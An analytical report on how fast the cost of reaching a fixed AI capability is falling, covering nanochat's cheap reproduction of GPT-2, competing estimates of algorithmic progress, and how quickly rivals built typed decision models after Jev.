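Before nanochat, Karpathy wrote llm.c, a compact training program in C and CUDA. In May 2024 it could train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). Karpathy also used it that year to reproduce the largest GPT-2, for $672 according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026). When nanochat came out in October 2025, Willison wrote in *nanochat* (2025) that a model trained with it for 12 hours slightly outperformed GPT-2.

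| Date | Program | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 | about 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 | about 12 | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $40 |

The last row is the latest record in RepoPilot's summary of the repository, dated 14 March 2026. *Nanochat*, a guide to the code, gives the record's CORE score as 0.2626. The 2024 row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Karpathy matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag instead of CORE. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

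The 2019 price of $43,008 is estimated from cloud rates for 32 TPUs (Google's processors for machine learning) running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The price has since fallen 589-fold to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year for seven years. At $40, the fall is more than 1,000-fold.

### Estimating the computing

To find out where the savings came from, one has to know how many arithmetic operations each run needed. A common rule of thumb is

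operations ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about four more, because at every layer the program computes the effect on the loss of both the layer's weights and its inputs. N leaves out parameters that the model only looks up in a table, such as the vectors for its input tokens.

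The leaderboard gives enough detail about the January run to check the rule. The run took 16,704 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 8.76 billion tokens. Karpathy set the ratio at 12 tokens per parameter, so the number of parameters, N, is 730 million. The rule gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the program counted 4.3 × 10¹⁹. The rule is 11% too low because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

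For GPT-2, N is 1.5 billion. OpenAI didn't publish D, but Gundlach uses an estimate of 100 billion tokens, about ten passes through the training text. That makes 9 × 10²⁰ operations, 21 times as many as the January run.

### Splitting the fall in price

The January run was cheaper partly because an H100 cost $3 an hour, while a TPU had cost $8, a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of 224 came from using 24 processor-hours instead of 5,376.

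Faster hardware accounts for little of the factor of 221. Gundlach lists a peak of 420 trillion operations per second for the TPU device that Google rented out at $8 an hour, and 1,979 trillion for an H100. But the January run used 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's figure for that applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the processor can skip. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the relevant peak is about 990 trillion, 2.4 times the TPU's. Software, data and training methods account for the remaining factor of 94.

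With the operation counts above, that remainder splits further into better utilisation and less arithmetic.

| Factor | 2019 | January 2026 | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per processor-hour | $8 | $3 | 2.7-fold |
| Peak speed, operations per second | 420 trillion | 990 trillion | 2.4-fold |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5-fold |
| Operations needed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21-fold |

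The last two rows are less certain than the first two because Gundlach thinks the operation count for GPT-2 could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If GPT-2 was trained on 300 billion tokens, the January run needed 62 times fewer operations but utilisation improved only 1.5-fold, so the product of the two factors is still 94.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI used 32 TPU chips or 32 four-chip devices. Karpathy refers to "chips", but Google's $8 price was for a device with four of them. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, its bill at Google's prices was about $10,800, and the fall to $73 was 147-fold. An H100 would then be eight or nine times as fast as each processor it replaced, and software, data and methods would account for about a 25-fold improvement. The guide to the nanochat code lists 256 TPUs for GPT-2. If that number counts cores, it matches 32 devices with eight cores each,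 which makes the $43,000 figure more plausible.

Other estimates of the gain on fixed hardware vary widely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites two for the smallest GPT-2. Parker Whitfill estimated that training time had fallen 707-fold since 2019, while Gundlach estimated that cost had fallen about 75-fold. A factor of 94 lies between these estimates, but they are too far apart to confirm it.

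### What changed in the training

Many of nanochat's improvements come from modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't trained on, meaning it typically gives the right next token a probability of about 1 in 27. METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes, the llm.c result, to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

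Most of this speed-up came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. A language model helped classify the records, so this breakdown is approximate.

**Muon.** The most influential new idea was Muon, an optimiser. An optimiser decides how far to move each weight at each training step. The usual one, AdamW, chooses a step size for each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. The step that training suggests is itself a matrix, M, which one can write as

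M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S says how strong M is in each of them. A few directions are usually much stronger than the others, so an ordinary step mostly moves the weights that way. Muon sets every strength to 1 and uses U Vᵀ as the step, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

Finding U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead uses a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, the program scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

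X ← 1.5 X − 0.5 X Xᵀ X

This turns a strength of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. nanochat uses Muon for its weight matrices and AdamW for everything else. The contest's own ideas, including Muon, account for only a 1.6-fold speed-up in total, but Muon also works on much larger models and was used to train two from China, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

**Faster attention.** In a layer's attention step, the model compares each token with the ones before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. nanochat uses FlashAttention, software that makes these comparisons in small blocks that fit in the processor's fastest memory. This gives the same result, but the processor spends less time moving numbers. nanochat also makes fewer comparisons by limiting three of every four layers to the previous 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. In modded-nanogpt, one contributor got a 30%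 speed-up mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for limiting comparisons like this.

The nanochat leaderboard shows how much time several other changes saved.

| Record in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point, 24 layers | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic, 26 layers | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 5% |
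| 3 March | New training data, 24 layers | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | 11% |
| 14 March | More changes found by an AI agent | 1.65 | 8% |

**Lower precision.** Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles an H100's peak speed, but the record improved by only 4%. nanochat uses 8-bit numbers for only part of the computation, and they make each training step slightly less accurate. Karpathy also switched to a bigger model for this record, so the 4% doesn't measure the effect of precision alone.

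**Better data.** The largest saving came from replacing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, with Nvidia's ClimbMix. Karpathy had already tried three other collections, and all made the results worse, so even someone who knows the program well will find it hard to predict which data will help. The order of the documents also mattered. Although they had already been shuffled, Karpathy found that the default order was one of the worse ones.

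Part of the gain from data since 2019 may come from repeating it less. Gundlach points out that GPT-2's training went through its text about ten times, while newer runs usually use each document once. He suspects that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on a larger dataset of similar quality.

**Batch size and schedule.** The batch size is the number of tokens the program processes before it changes the weights. Karpathy had chosen half a million tokens by experimenting on a 12-layer model, but the 26-layer model worked better with a million. After doubling the batch size, he could also shorten training slightly. The schedule controls how the step size changes during a run. In January, Karpathy got a slightly better model by starting to reduce the step size halfway through the run instead of 60% of the way through.

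Karpathy does most of his experiments on 12-layer models, which take about five minutes, or $2, to train. Many of the improvements carry over to larger models, but some don't, and he recommends checking settings at the final size.

### What the $73 doesn't pay for

The 589-fold fall is a saving on catch-up, since Karpathy started with a known target, published methods and a choice of ready-made datasets.

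Like most headline prices, the $73 also leaves out the work of finding the improvements. In a later note on modded-nanogpt, METR (2026) estimates that each 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. The estimate rests on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about other records, so it could be far off. A 1% saving on a $73 run is 73 cents, so if improving nanochat takes similar effort, someone would have to train the model about 3,400 times to recover the cost. The work makes financial sense only if many people use the result or it also helps train more expensive models, as Muon did.

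The under-$100 figure also excludes failed experiments. The modded-nanogpt history contains only record-setting attempts, and Karpathy lists several ideas that he tried in nanochat without success.

Repeated tuning to one score may also make the new models look better than they are. Karpathy chose ClimbMix after comparing results on the same tests he uses to declare a record. He reduces the risk by also tracking the loss on separate text and accepting only changes that should work for models of other sizes. OpenAI, by contrast, couldn't have tuned GPT-2 to CORE because CORE didn't exist yet. Gundlach raises a related concern that FineWeb-Edu may improve HellaSwag scores because its text resembles the test, rather than because it is better training data in general. A nanochat model that matches GPT-2 on CORE could therefore be worse at other tasks, such as writing fiction.

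GPT-2's level is also very low by current standards. Karpathy compares talking to the finished chatbot to talking to a kindergartener. In October 2025 he spent about $800, roughly ten times as much, to train a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 38 billion tokens. The *nanochat* documentation from that time says the model beat GPT-2 but still fell dramatically short of GPT-5. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, a far more capable model from 2024, took about 110,000 times as many GPU-hours as the $73 run.

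## Estimating how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and January 2026, but GPT-2 is only one model, and a weak one by current standards. To estimate a general rate, researchers compare many models released over several years. Their estimates of how fast the computing needed for training falls range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

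### How to calculate the rate

A researcher first picks a test and a score, such as 75% on a set of science questions. The researcher then lists the models that reach the score, with each model's release date and the number of operations its training took. For the cost of running a model, the researcher records the price of answering the questions instead. The next step is to go through the list by date and keep only the models that cost less than every earlier one. Here is an example with invented costs:

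| Released | Cost | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,000 | Yes |
| July 2023 | 1,500 | No |
| January 2024 | 250 | Yes |
| January 2025 | 40 | Yes |

A cost that falls by the same factor every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms of the three remaining costs are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6, so the best-fitting line falls by 0.7 a year. The conversion is

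yearly factor = 10^(yearly fall in the logarithm)

which gives 10^0.7, or about 5-fold a year. Researchers usually repeat this for many scores and average the results.

With only two data points, the annual rate of decline can be estimated by dividing the old cost by the new one and converting that ratio to a yearly rate. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes Stanford's AI Index on the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This is a 286-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

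The alternative to drawing lines is to fit one equation to all the models, including those that were never the cheapest. A simple version is

capability = k × log(operations) + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δ in a year, the same capability takes e^(Δ/k) times fewer operations. With k = 0.5 and a rise of 0.9, for example, the yearly factor is e^1.8, or 6. The answer is very sensitive to k. With the same rise in b, halving k makes it 37-fold and doubling k makes it 2.5-fold.

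### What goes wrong at each step

The first problem is the test used to measure capability. Developers can tune their models to a well-known test, and its answers can leak into training data. Newer and cheaper models then score higher without being more capable, so the cost seems to fall faster than it does. Tests also become too easy within a few years, so each one yields only a few years of data.

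The list of models is incomplete because companies often keep the training details of their leading models secret. If the first model to reach a score is missing, the line starts too late and at the wrong cost. Few models get exactly the same score, so researchers group models whose scores fall within a narrow band. A newer model near the top of the band isn't quite comparable with an older one near the bottom.

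Outside estimates of training cost can be several-fold too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel out, because a model with an underestimated cost is likely to look like the cheapest so far and end up on the line, while one with an overestimated cost usually drops out. If the last model in the example really cost 80 instead of 40, the rate would be 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

The trend line is often fitted to only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, a fivefold fall in one month becomes a 244-million-fold fall (5^12). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) warns about results like this. The two companies probably differed in how efficiently they trained their models, since nobody's methods improved that much in a month.

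Converting to a yearly factor assumes the cost falls at a steady rate. Prices for running models have fallen fastest just after a capability first appeared, so a rate measured over its first months is too high for later years.

### Estimates for training

Researchers have tried for years to separate the effects of better methods from those of better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) focuses on algorithms alone, on the grounds that hardware trends were already fairly easy to measure.

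The most widely used estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given pre-training loss fell about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, calculated later with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the 3-fold rate with a model that took 10,000 H100 processors to train in 2022 and would take about 1,000 in 2024.

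In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used test scores instead of loss, combining many benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then fitted an equation like the one above. Their main estimate is 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models they used to find k. That step used only 12 models in three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. When they drew lines through the cheapest models instead, the central estimate was 10-fold a year, with individual results from 2 to 400. They consider this method less reliable and put it in an appendix.

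*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a higher estimate. It summarises Aaron Scher's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each level of the index. The median line fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the same slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold. One line fell about 30,000-fold a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can matter. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

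He also compared two models from one company, which avoids the GPT-5 and Grok problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much computing to train, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model answers with long chains of reasoning, and the extra tokens make it more expensive to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

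| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Cheapest models | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Cheapest models | 16 or 60 | 2–200 |

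The ranges overlap almost completely, so the studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's survey of this research, thinks the true figure for all training is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He supports a rate of several-fold with a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which came out five years earlier and took about as much computing to train. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He estimates an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with computing in other GPT models.

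### Estimates for running a model

Prices are easier to find than training costs because companies publish them. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers have less room to charge a premium because many companies can host the same model. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms.

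Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI later found a faster fall, which Epoch AI put at 13-fold a year in September 2026. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their method, which follows the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science, chess and other games, and counts the tokens each model uses as well as the price per token. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for $0.30 a question. (The score is rescaled for guessing, so 75% means 81.25% right answers.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

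That example is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the 13-fold average. Prices fell faster on mathematics, by 50% to 52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year), than on games, where they fell by 39% to 43% a quarter (about 7- to 9-fold a year). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the data only go back to 2023 and that anything shown for earlier years is extrapolated.

These figures describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks how prices changed across the whole market. Zhu collected published prices for several hundred models with capability estimates and fitted

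log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

so that the month effects track the price of a token at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is only 1.7-fold. A conventional price index, which follows each model's own price over time, fell by 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and a conventional index misses that improvement.

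Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the difference between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability, which fell 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. But Zhu's comparison starts in January 2025, when 14 models had already passed the lower threshold and 7 had passed the higher one. Emberson and Roodman start when the first model reaches a score, which is when prices fall fastest. They also measure cost per question, which can fall even if the price per token doesn't, because a model may use fewer tokens.

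In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens even as each token got cheaper. The result depended on the window length used in the calculation. The price per task fell more slowly than the price per token with seven-month windows, but faster with 13-month windows. Zhu has since withdrawn the finding because the data don't establish it. Token counts for older models were measured only in mid-2026, and Zhu thinks a reliable answer would need counts recorded every month.

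### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study used loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Training a model on worked examples can make it much better at answering science questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Estimates based on benchmark scores include this improvement, so they should show the cost falling faster.

**Post-training.** Scher's estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 study deliberately left out. These gains can be large. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models needed about ten times less training computing to reach the same scores on GPQA and a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement on some benchmarks as being as large as that from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But no one has a good estimate of the yearly rate.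 Companies publish little about how much computing they use for post-training, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin. Anthropic has used an informal figure of 3-fold a year without explaining it. If that were right, multiplying it by the 3-fold gain from pre-training would give 9-fold a year, close to Ho's best guess.

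**Distillation.** When a small model learns from a large one, researchers usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT took 3% of the computing that BERT had needed, so the measured cost fell 33-fold. The full cost per distilled model is

cost of the small model + cost of the large model ÷ number of small models trained from it

If BERT cost 100 units, the first model distilled from it cost 103 in total, which is no saving. If 50 models share the same teacher, each costs 5, a 20-fold saving. Whether to count the teacher depends on the question. An estimate of how cheaply a newcomer could match an existing model should exclude it, provided the newcomer can use the teacher's outputs, while an estimate of how much training methods have improved should include it. Distillation also can't explain progress at the frontier in the same way, because the most capable model has no better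 model to learn from.

Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, although developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

**Leaked and over-practised tests.** Zhu measured how much suspect benchmarks affect the results. The capability scale depends on ten older tests that link early models to recent ones. On six of them, scores differed between older and newer models in a way that leaked answers could explain, though so could other differences between generations of models. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). But in the version of the calculation that treats each capability estimate as exact, the yearly fall in price shrank from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. A price index depends on how far apart models are, not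 just on their order, so a benchmark good enough for choosing the best model can still give a badly wrong rate.

**Competition.** A price includes the seller's profit, which can shrink when rivals catch up, even if the cost of running the model stays the same. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of a newly reached score fell by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until others match it, but they didn't test this. An early fall in price may therefore be a poor measure of how much cheaper it has become to build or run such a model.

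The period matters too. The 3-fold estimate stops in 2023, just as Scher's data begin, so progress may simply have sped up.

### What "algorithmic progress" measures

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, thinks most of the efficiency gain since 2018 came from a few big changes, better data, and engineering that eventually reaches a limit (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He disagrees with the many people who read a rate of 3-fold a year as a steady flow of new ideas, each making training a little more efficient.

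He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the switch to the Transformer and a correction in 2022 known as Chinchilla scaling, when developers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. He puts engineering work such as FlashAttention in a separate category because its gains are limited, since a processor can't run at more than 100% of its peak speed. The remaining categories are better data, techniques for handling long texts, and changes like reasoning that he doesn't think can sensibly be expressed as efficiency.

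His objection to the 3-fold estimate is about scale. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times as much computing in a large training run as in a small one. If developers adopt it once and then spend seven years training bigger models without any new ideas, the measured saving still grows tenfold. The 2024 study would count this as seven years of algorithmic progress.

Byrnes took this argument from another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested it experimentally. According to Epoch AI's survey, they trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*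 says computing for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. That growth would nearly double the advantage every year with no new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the older methods at 10²³ operations is more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, and the other changes they tested added little.

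Their largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, so the estimate for 10²³ assumes that the trend continues over a further 100,000-fold increase in computing. Ho thinks the result is important but doesn't consider it settled. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism of one of his own papers, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping this assumption could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

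One person who replied to Byrnes listed techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited the Muon optimiser alone with doubling efficiency. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the paper only tried to explain progress up to 2023, before most of those techniques appeared. Another commenter noted that models from different years used similar amounts of computing, so the 2024 study could in principle separate the effects of time and scale, but added that the data were very noisy. Byrnes revised his first version after a commenter showed that large training runs had used 30% to 55% of their processors' peak speed since 2019. Engineers have worked hard to keep that share from falling as the number of processors grows, but that work hasn't made each processor much more productive.

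Byrnes and a commenter also disagreed about distillation, which Byrnes thinks explains most of the 3-fold yearly fall in the cost of running models. The commenter argued that it gives a one-time gain, because small models then improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows a smaller student. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer teacher might score the same as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one, and it would cost less to run. His argument seems right, but it implies that distillation will keep making small models cheaper only if frontier models keep improving.

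Byrnes also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were producing gains of about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would compound to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more processors, its utilisation of them drops from 60% to 40%, and it then restores utilisation to 60%, it might record a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, even though its count of processors already includes that gain. A commenter objected that Amodei meant only the current rate. In the same passage, Amodei cited a lower estimate, from 2020, of 1.68-fold a year.

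Developers had adopted both the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling by 2023, so nearly any model that someone might want to match now already uses them. These two advances therefore can't make catch-up much cheaper. If the fast rates since 2023 are real, they must come mainly from better data, distillation, post-training and smaller technical improvements. Ho also favours better data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because models have kept improving without much growth in training compute. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on many benchmarks.

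The scale argument may also help explain why the cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell more slowly than most of these estimates would predict. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and small training runs benefit least from changes whose gains grow with scale.

### How long a thousandfold fall would take

If the cost falls by a constant factor f each year, it falls a thousandfold in log(1,000) ÷ log(f) years. The training estimates cover only the amount of computing needed, not its falling price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a yearly increase of about 1.3-fold in the computing a dollar buys. Multiplying f by 1.3 accounts for this.

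| Yearly fall in computing | Years to a thousandfold fall in computing | Years to a thousandfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024 with a published training cost of $5.576 million. A thousandfold fall would bring that to about $5,600, which many individuals could afford. Counting only the fall in the computing needed, this would happen in 2031 at 3-fold a year, in late 2028 at 6-fold, in mid-2027 at 16-fold, and by September 2026 at 60-fold. Depending on the rate, a government that wants to limit access to a dangerous capability would have anywhere from less than two years to about six before many individuals could afford to train a model that has it.

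The shortest times in the table are the most doubtful. Scher's data cover about two and a half years, and many of his trend lines cover less than one, so the estimated time for a thousandfold fall at 60-fold a year depends on a brief rapid fall continuing. The cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, even with cheaper hardware. At that pace, a thousandfold fall takes more than seven years, longer than any time in the table. But 3-fold a year is probably too slow for matching a recent model, because that rate leaves out post-training and a newcomer can learn from the outputs of better models.

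A slowing rate also changes when the savings arrive. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the price of running models fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. If the rate declined steadily between those points and then stayed at 32%, a thousandfold fall would take about 2.7 years, the same as at a constant rate of 13-fold a year. But the first tenfold fall would take seven months, and the last would take about 16 months.

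## Capabilities that organisations built within a year

The yearly factors in the previous section measure how quickly a known capability gets cheaper, but not how long an organisation needs to build it, because a company also has to hire people, get processors, collect data and find out what works. Companies often seem to match a rival within months or even weeks, but the figure depends on the start and end dates chosen and on what the company already had.

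### Rules for timing a build

Catch-up time starts when a rival releases the capability, and it measures how long the rival's lead lasted. Build time starts when the founders set up the company or team, and it is a better guide to how long a newcomer would take. For example, Meta announced a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang in June 2025, and the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a build time of a little over nine months. But Meta had released its first Llama language model in February 2023, so its experience with large models went back more than three years.

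The build time should end on the day the model becomes publicly available, provided that someone outside the company later finds it roughly as good as the rival's. The assessment should be independent because a company can choose which of its own test results to publish. Counting up to the date of that assessment would add the testers' time to the builder's.

Each case should also include a list of what the company had at the start, such as processors, experienced staff, training code, an earlier model of its own, or another company's model or outputs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a quick build that starts from one is good evidence of what newcomers could do. But it is little help in estimating how long the same capability takes to build from scratch, because someone else has already done the pre-training.

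### Typed decision models after Jev

TypeSafe released Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text, on 15 September 2026. Rivals appeared almost at once.

| Model | Maker | Date in 2026 | Days after Jev | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Convai Innovations | 18 September | 3 | BERT-type encoder |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | Fastino | 24 September | 9 | Encoder |
| d1 | Liquid AI | 29 September | 14 | Not public |
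| Clef | Cloudflare | 1 October | 16 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | 1 October | 16 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Strands Decider 2B | Amazon Web Services | 1 October | 16 | Qwen3.5-2B |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | OpenAI | 6 October | 21 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Microsoft | by 13 October | 28 | Qwen |

The dates for Fastino, Liquid AI, Perplexity and Amazon come from *The Decision Engine*, a newsletter article. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) appeared on 1 October, and Smith reported Microsoft's release on 13 October. OpenAI's date is for the version that researchers tested, though the company had previewed the service a week earlier. By November, *XDecideBench* (2026) could compare eleven such models from ten makers.

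Most of the makers were quick because they started from an existing language model. Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* describes the usual design as a small model, nearly always a version of Alibaba's Qwen, with extra layers for the questions and answers. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) lists Qwen models behind the products of Perplexity, Cloudflare and AutoTrust AI. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) records that OpenAI had its own model to start from.

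*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains the extra layers, or head, in Clef. The software puts the text and all the questions and options into one prompt and runs the language model once. The head takes the model's internal vectors for each question and option. It updates each option's vector with information from the text's vectors, refines the question vectors in four further layers, and scores each option by how well it fits the question. At the model sizes in that study, the head has 27 to 32 million parameters, while Clef's language model has 27 billion. The code for the head and a recipe for training it are free. Cloudflare also fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, according to *The Decision Engine*, but it keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't work out what Clef cost to train.

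The head and the extra training added little accuracy. When Šuppa and Kopčan read the option probabilities directly from Qwen3.8-27B, it scored a median of 1.7 points below Clef. By 2021, researchers had already published ways of getting label probabilities from language models. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers that came out within nine days of Jev's release. They found no sign that typed decision models were more accurate than comparable ways of reading probabilities from an ordinary model. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

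Some of the rivals did match Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan tested several models on 13 tasks, using questions they had optimised for Jev. Jev's median lead was 0.3 points over Clef, 1.0 over Microsoft-Decision-1, 4.4 over GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 4.6 over Clef-flash, Cloudflare's smaller model. The rivals might have done better with questions optimised for them. On the other hand, Clef did much better than Jev on several test sets that draw on two public datasets for which Cloudflare reports results, and Šuppa and Kopčan didn't check whether any of the models had trained on test data. With that caveat, Clef caught up with Jev's accuracy in 16 days and Microsoft's model in about 28, while OpenAI's fell a little short.

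Clef did better in Cloudflare's own tests. IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出开放权重决策 AI 模型 Clef-omni，新增支持音频 / 视频输入* (2026) lists ten benchmarks, and Clef beat Jev on eight of them, by as much as 31 points on one about household appliances. It lost by 9 points on a test of when a model should call an outside tool. Cloudflare chose the benchmarks, so the independent comparison counts for more.

Clef matched Jev's accuracy at a higher price. It costs $0.24 per million input tokens, nearly six times Jev's $0.042, and Cloudflare charges for output as well. On 9 October, Cloudflare cut the price of Clef-flash, a less accurate model than Clef, from $0.09 to $0.038. Perplexity charges $0.04 for a model about as big as Clef, so prices are a weak guide to what these models cost to run. Almeida (2026) concedes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised.

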